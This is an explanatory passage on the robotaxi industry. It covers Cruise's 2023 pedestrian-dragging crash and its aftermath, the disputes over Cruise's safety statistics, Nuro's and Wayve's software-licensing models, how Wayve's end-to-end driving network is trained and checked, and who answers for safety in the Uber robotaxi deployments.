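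The DMV's suspension did far more damage. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe around pedestrians after a collision and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, but it could no longer sell driverless rides in its main market. Two days later it paused driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The updated software would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

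### Was Cruise safer than human drivers?

Less than a week before the crash, Cruise had published figures suggesting that its cars were much safer than human ride-hail drivers. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, working with GM and Cruise, had studied 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. They tried to count every crash, including minor ones that drivers never report to the police, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles.

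Cruise compared this with its first million driverless miles. It calculated that its cars had 65% fewer crashes, 94% fewer crashes that they mainly caused, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Ride-hail drivers in the same city were a sensible comparison, because city driving produces many more minor crashes than motorway driving. But the result implies only about 23 Cruise crashes, few of which would have been serious. Cruise had also driven many of the miles late at night, before its largest expansion.

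Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Using crashes reported in California, she estimated in 2023 that Cruise's cars had non-fatal crashes at about eight times the rate of average human drivers, and Waymo's at about four times. Her comparison probably made the robotaxis look worse than they were, since their operators had to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report. Much of the disagreement is over which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare the cars with.

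Koopman objected that Cruise had driven too few miles to know whether its cars were safer than human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatal crashes or fewer per 100 million miles. At that rate, the five million miles Cruise had driven by October 2023 would produce about 0.06 deaths, so the fact that its cars had caused none was no evidence that they were safer. Koopman also criticised Exponent for changing its standard of comparison. Exponent compared the car with a human driver when asking whether it could have braked in time, but treated it as an immature machine when it lost track of the woman.

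Cruise's figures may well have been right about minor crashes, but they were not enough to show that its cars were safer overall. Later data from other fleets are mixed. Waymo had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles to September 2025. Tesla's small Austin fleet had reported 14 crashes by January 2026, although most of its cars had safety monitors on board.

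### Did pressure to grow cause the failure?

Cruise was under pressure to grow. In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Vogt later aimed for $1 billion in revenue in 2025. In 2022 an employee anonymously warned the CPUC that the company was launching before it was ready. After the crash, The New York Times reported that insiders blamed Vogt for putting speed ahead of safety, and The Intercept published internal warnings that the cars might not be careful enough around children.

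Cruise's desire to expand also affected how it handled the crash. Its managers were already due to meet the head of the DMV on 3 October to discuss enlarging the San Francisco fleet. That day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

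The missing safety driver is the clearest link between Cruise's growth and the injury. Koopman argued that Cruise had removed safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise faults Cruise for putting driverless deployment first. Every robotaxi company has to remove safety drivers eventually, but Cruise did so while its cars were still regularly getting in the way of fire crews.

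Growth doesn't explain everything, though, because a fleet of ten driverless cars could have had the same map error and the same error in locating the woman. Complaints about blocked streets may also have contributed to the car pulling over. Koopman suggested that criticism of stranded cars could have encouraged Cruise to make them move without waiting for remote assistance, though he had no direct evidence that it did.

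SoftBank's money is harder to blame. SoftBank had promised Cruise a payment once the cars were ready for deployment, which gave Cruise a reason to launch early, but SoftBank never paid it and sold its stake a month after the public launch. Cruise started charging for driverless rides, expanded to Phoenix and Austin, and won its larger San Francisco permit, all after GM had bought SoftBank out.

GM was therefore more responsible for the pace than SoftBank, although Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". GM set ambitious revenue targets, paid for the expansion and let Vogt decide when the cars were ready. SoftBank helped finance Cruise, but there is no good evidence that it pushed the company into those decisions.

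### GM ends the robotaxi business

Cruise returned to the roads in 2024, but only with safety drivers. On 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that running a robotaxi fleet was not GM's core business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. Microsoft, which had invested in 2021 and still held its stake, expected to write off about $800 million.

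GM bought out the other shareholders in February 2025, then laid off about half of Cruise's remaining staff. It kept engineers and software for its own cars. GM is now using Cruise's driving models, simulation tools and data from its five million driverless miles to develop a system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways. GM plans to introduce the system in 2028 on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

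## Nuro and Wayve: from building vehicles to licensing software

Nuro and Wayve, the two self-driving companies SoftBank still backs, supply software for cars that other companies build. They avoid much of the cost GM had at Cruise, where it paid for the engineers, the cars and the taxi service. Nuro adopted this approach only after years of building its own delivery vehicles.

### Nuro's delivery vehicles

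Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, two engineers from Google's self-driving project, founded Nuro in 2016. On 11 February 2019, Nuro announced a $940 million investment from Vision Fund 1 at a valuation of $2.7 billion (Nuro, 2019). Nuro was already delivering groceries in Arizona for the supermarket chain Kroger, and it used the money to develop small electric vehicles that carried only goods.

A delivery vehicle is an easier place to start than a taxi. It can be narrow, light and slow, and it can brake as hard as necessary because nobody is inside. Nuro's second model, the R2, had no seats, steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. Federal rules still required mirrors, a certified windscreen and a reversing camera that met a driver's needs. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted the R2 from these requirements, the first such exemption for a self-driving vehicle. The agency allowed Nuro to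 put up to 5,000 R2s on the road over two years, provided it reported on their performance.

Nuro fell far short of that number. Investors valued it at $8.6 billion in November 2021, when it raised $600 million, but it laid off about 20% of its staff a year later and about 30% of the rest in May 2023. It also postponed mass production of its third model. Nuro was paying for vehicles, a factory and driving software, while each delivery could bring in only a few dollars.

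In September 2024 Nuro began offering its software to carmakers and ride-hailing companies. The next year it raised $203 million from investors including Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia, at a valuation of $6 billion, 30% below its peak.

### The robotaxi with Lucid and Uber

Nuro's main customer is now Uber. In July 2025 the two companies and Lucid, a Californian maker of luxury electric cars, announced a robotaxi that passengers would book only through Uber. Uber first planned to deploy 20,000 of them and later raised that to at least 35,000. It has invested $500 million in Lucid and nearly $500 million in Nuro, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026).

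Nuro supplies the driving software, and Lucid builds the car, an SUV called the Gravity. Uber designs what the passenger sees and will own and operate the fleet. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) explains how Nuro and Lucid divide the braking. Nuro's software specifies a rate of deceleration. Lucid's systems then split the braking between the electric motors, which recover energy as they slow the car, and the hydraulic brakes. Sensors report how much braking force is available.

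The Gravity is an expensive taxi. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the passenger version starts at $81,750 without any self-driving equipment. Chris Lane's 2019 projection for SoftBank's ride-hailing stakes assumed that a complete robotaxi would cost about $50,000.

Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025, and Nuro began testing them with safety drivers that December, first in the Bay Area and later also in Houston. From April 2026, Uber employees could book rides with a safety driver on board. In May, the California DMV gave Nuro a permit for driverless tests in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph, Electrek reported. Nuro also used large-scale simulation and ran driverless cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignored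 right of way.

On 24 November 2026 Nuro announced that driverless tests had begun on public roads. They cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and the programme has more than 100 cars. Employees will be the first to take driverless rides. In June Nuro and its partners were promising a public launch in 2026, but they now expect it in the first quarter of 2027.

Even the new date leaves only about four months at most between the first driverless test on public roads and the first public ride, while Cruise took more than a year. Nuro has run driverless vehicles before, but they were much slower and carried no passengers. The service will also need further permits from both California agencies before it can charge for driverless rides.

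According to Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for emergency services in Texas, a driverless Gravity keeps to surface streets and stops in snow, heavy rain or heavy fog. After a crash it stays where it is, and Nuro sends staff to tow it. That rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because a car that always stays put after a collision has to detect the collision but doesn't need to identify what kind it was.

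### How Wayve's software drives

Wayve has never built its own cars. Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, two machine-learning researchers at Cambridge, founded it in 2017 on the idea that a car could learn to drive from examples, without engineers writing rules for it.

A conventional system leaves perception, localization, prediction and planning to separate modules, and engineers decide what each module passes to the next. Wayve uses an end-to-end model, a single trained neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. It works roughly like this:

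1. Cameras around the car record the scene many times a second. Some versions add radar or lidar. The model also receives the car's speed and the route, much as a driver gets directions from a satnav.
2. The network turns the recent images into a long list of numbers that represents the scene, including how things are moving. Training determines what these numbers stand for.
3. From these numbers the network produces a path and speed for the next few seconds. Ordinary control software turns them into steering, acceleration and braking, and the cycle starts again.

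The model learns mainly from recordings of people driving. During training, it receives the images from one moment and predicts what the driver did next. A program measures the error in the prediction, then slightly changes the network's internal settings to reduce it. After many millions of examples, the model slows down for a zebra crossing because drivers in the recordings did, even though nobody wrote a rule for it.

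Copying alone has a known weakness, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Suppose a model has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each of $T$ steps, and never recovers after the first one. The expected number of steps it gets wrong is then about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

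If it recovered at once, the number of errors would be only $\varepsilon T$. In the bad case, doubling the length of the drive quadruples the errors. Waymo's researchers ran into this problem in 2018, when they found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for a model that only copied them. They had to add artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path.

Wayve can train its driving model on the moments when safety drivers take over, which show the model how to correct its mistakes. It also uses simulation, with GAIA models that generate video of streets that responds to what the car does. If the driving model brakes, the car slows in the next frames. Wayve trained the first version of GAIA on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Engineers can use such a model to simulate a child running out from behind a van many times without endangering anyone. But GAIA is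 itself a neural network trained on recorded driving, so it probably reproduces the rarest events least reliably.

### New cities

Wayve's main advantage should be in cities that a car is entering for the first time, because its model needs only an ordinary navigation route, not a detailed map. That matters a great deal to carmakers because their customers will drive wherever they like.

In 2019 Wayve's researchers trained a model on about 30 hours of human driving and tested it in simple traffic on 35 km of unfamiliar routes on real city roads. Wayve began testing in the United States in 2024, and reported that about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, had brought the system up to the standard it had reached in Britain. In 2025 the system drove in 90 cities in 90 days.

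These tests support the claim that the model can adapt to new places. They provide much less evidence about whether it is safe enough to drive alone, because safety drivers were present and Wayve chose what to measure. Waymo uses maps and has still expanded, running about 4,000 cars in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Mapping a new city costs money, but a well-funded company can afford it.

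The two approaches are also becoming more alike. Waymo now uses large trained models throughout its system, and Nuro titled its March 2026 post about driving in Tokyo "One Model, All Roads".

### Why an end-to-end model is harder to check

After the Cruise crash, Exponent traced the dragging to specific errors in the map and in where the software had placed the woman, so Cruise could change how its software responded to a collision. An end-to-end model has no detailed map to mislabel, but it also might not contain any single value that means "the pedestrian is beside the car". If it drove on after a similar crash, its engineers might not know why. They could retrain it on similar cases, but they would then have to check that it had not become worse at something else.

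In 2016, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner explained the problem that trained networks pose for safety engineers. Engineers normally write down what each part of a system must do and test the part against those requirements. With a trained network, training examples replace the written requirements, and nobody can read through millions of examples to find what is missing.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from recordings of good driving. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the model's input includes the light, it may learn to brake when the light is on and give too little weight to pedestrians. It would then match the recordings almost perfectly but fail on the road. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in simulated driving that year. Because stopped cars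 in the recordings usually stayed stopped for a while, some models learned to stop and not set off again.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driving systems to carmakers, argues that copying people also teaches bad habits. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a model trained on them will tend to do the same. Mobileye prefers to combine trained parts with explicit rules. It has an interest in making this argument because it competes with Wayve, but the objection is still sound. Wayve can remove bad driving from its recordings only if it has some other way to recognise it.

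Wayve replies that separate modules are less transparent than they look. Most of them are neural networks too, and each one passes on a simplified description that may leave out important details, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. Uber ATG's software failed partly in this way in Tempe, when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. Wayve also trains its models to produce outputs people can examine, such as distance estimates. Its LINGO models can comment on what the car is doing, and Wayve (2026) describes them as a way to train and explain driving models in natural language.

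Being able to examine the model's outputs helps, but a sentence such as "I am slowing for the cyclist" may describe the scene plausibly without giving the actual cause of the braking. For now the critics have the better case on driverless cars, because Waymo has 127 million driverless miles and Wayve has no comparable record. The objections matter less for assisted driving, where a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes and where Wayve has its main agreements with carmakers.

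### Wayve's investors and carmakers

SoftBank led Wayve's $1.05 billion round in May 2024 and received a seat on its board, which it never obtained at Uber. In February 2026 Wayve raised another $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, the same valuation Nuro had reached in 2021. Vision Fund 2 led that round with the venture capital firms Eclipse and Balderton, and Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also invested. Uber promised a further $300 million if Wayve's robotaxis reached certain milestones, much as SoftBank had once done with Cruise.

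Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in the next version of ProPILOT, its assisted-driving system, starting in Japan in the 2027 financial year. It announced the plan in April 2025 and in December 2025 agreed to offer the system across a wide range of models. Nissan's prototype had 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, so Wayve's approach is not limited to cameras. If Nissan sells the system in large numbers, Wayve could earn licence fees from far more cars than a robotaxi company could afford to own.

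Wayve also has an agreement with Mercedes-Benz. But Mercedes already works with Nvidia on assisted driving, and with the Chinese company Momenta on cars for China, so Wayve will have to compete for a place in Mercedes models. A carmaker can switch suppliers for the next generation of cars, which limits what Wayve can charge.

### The London service

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Anyone who books an ordinary Uber may be offered one at no extra cost, and can refuse it. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports. Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

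Every car has a safety driver because of the type of licence the companies used. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers ordinary Ubers. The law requires these vehicles to have a licensed driver, who is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving.

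Since 15 May Britain has also had an Automated Passenger Services permit, which can cover driverless trials. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency issues it, but needs TfL's consent for a taxi-like service in London. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, advises applicants to contact several agencies before applying and to expect to provide a lot of evidence. By early September no company had completed the first stage of the process in London.

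Popa says the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. The licence does require a driver, but that doesn't explain why Uber and Wayve chose that licence. They had said all along that they would start with a driver at the wheel, and they probably could not have obtained consent for anything else this year. The London Assembly's transport committee still had questions about passengers' safety and did not expect TfL to approve fully driverless operation yet.

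The trial will not settle those questions by itself. If each of the 15 cars drove 50,000 miles in the year, they would cover 750,000 miles in total, less than the first million driverless miles on which Cruise based its safety claims. The trial can show how often the drivers have to take over, which would be useful if Wayve publishes the figures.

### Who answers for safety?

Cruise wrote its own software, ran its own taxi service and employed its own remote assistance staff, and its parent company built the cars. When the California DMV wanted to stop the service, it had one company to suspend. Licensing divides these jobs:

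| | Cruise in 2023 | Lucid robotaxi | Wayve in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Cruise | Nuro | Wayve |
| Car | GM | Lucid | Ford |
| Passenger app | Cruise | Uber | Uber |
| Person at the wheel | None | None, once the public service opens | Licensed private hire driver |

During the Lucid tests, Nuro is still clearly in charge. It holds the DMV permit and, according to its Texas plan, owns the cars and is responsible for the emergency hotline and remote operations. After the launch, Uber will own and operate the fleet. If a Lucid Gravity then brakes too late, Nuro's software may have sent the brake command too late, or Lucid's brakes may have applied too little force. Data recorded where the two systems connect could show which happened, if someone keeps the records and all three companies share them.

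Such a boundary worked badly in Tempe, where Uber ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's software. After Herzberg's death, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. Wayve's drivers in London are in a similar position.

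Dividing the work could also make the cars safer. GM let Cruise's managers decide when their own cars were ready. Uber requires every self-driving car on its app to meet its safety guidelines, and it has other suppliers if Nuro's cars don't meet them. But Uber has invested nearly $500 million in Nuro and wants the service to open, so it has an interest in approving Nuro's cars.

A regulator can avoid much of this confusion by naming one company in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. Each approved self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that answers for how it drives, and a car that travels without a responsible person inside must also have a licensed operator to oversee the journey. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Until then, the person behind the wheel of a Wayve car in London answers for how it drives.
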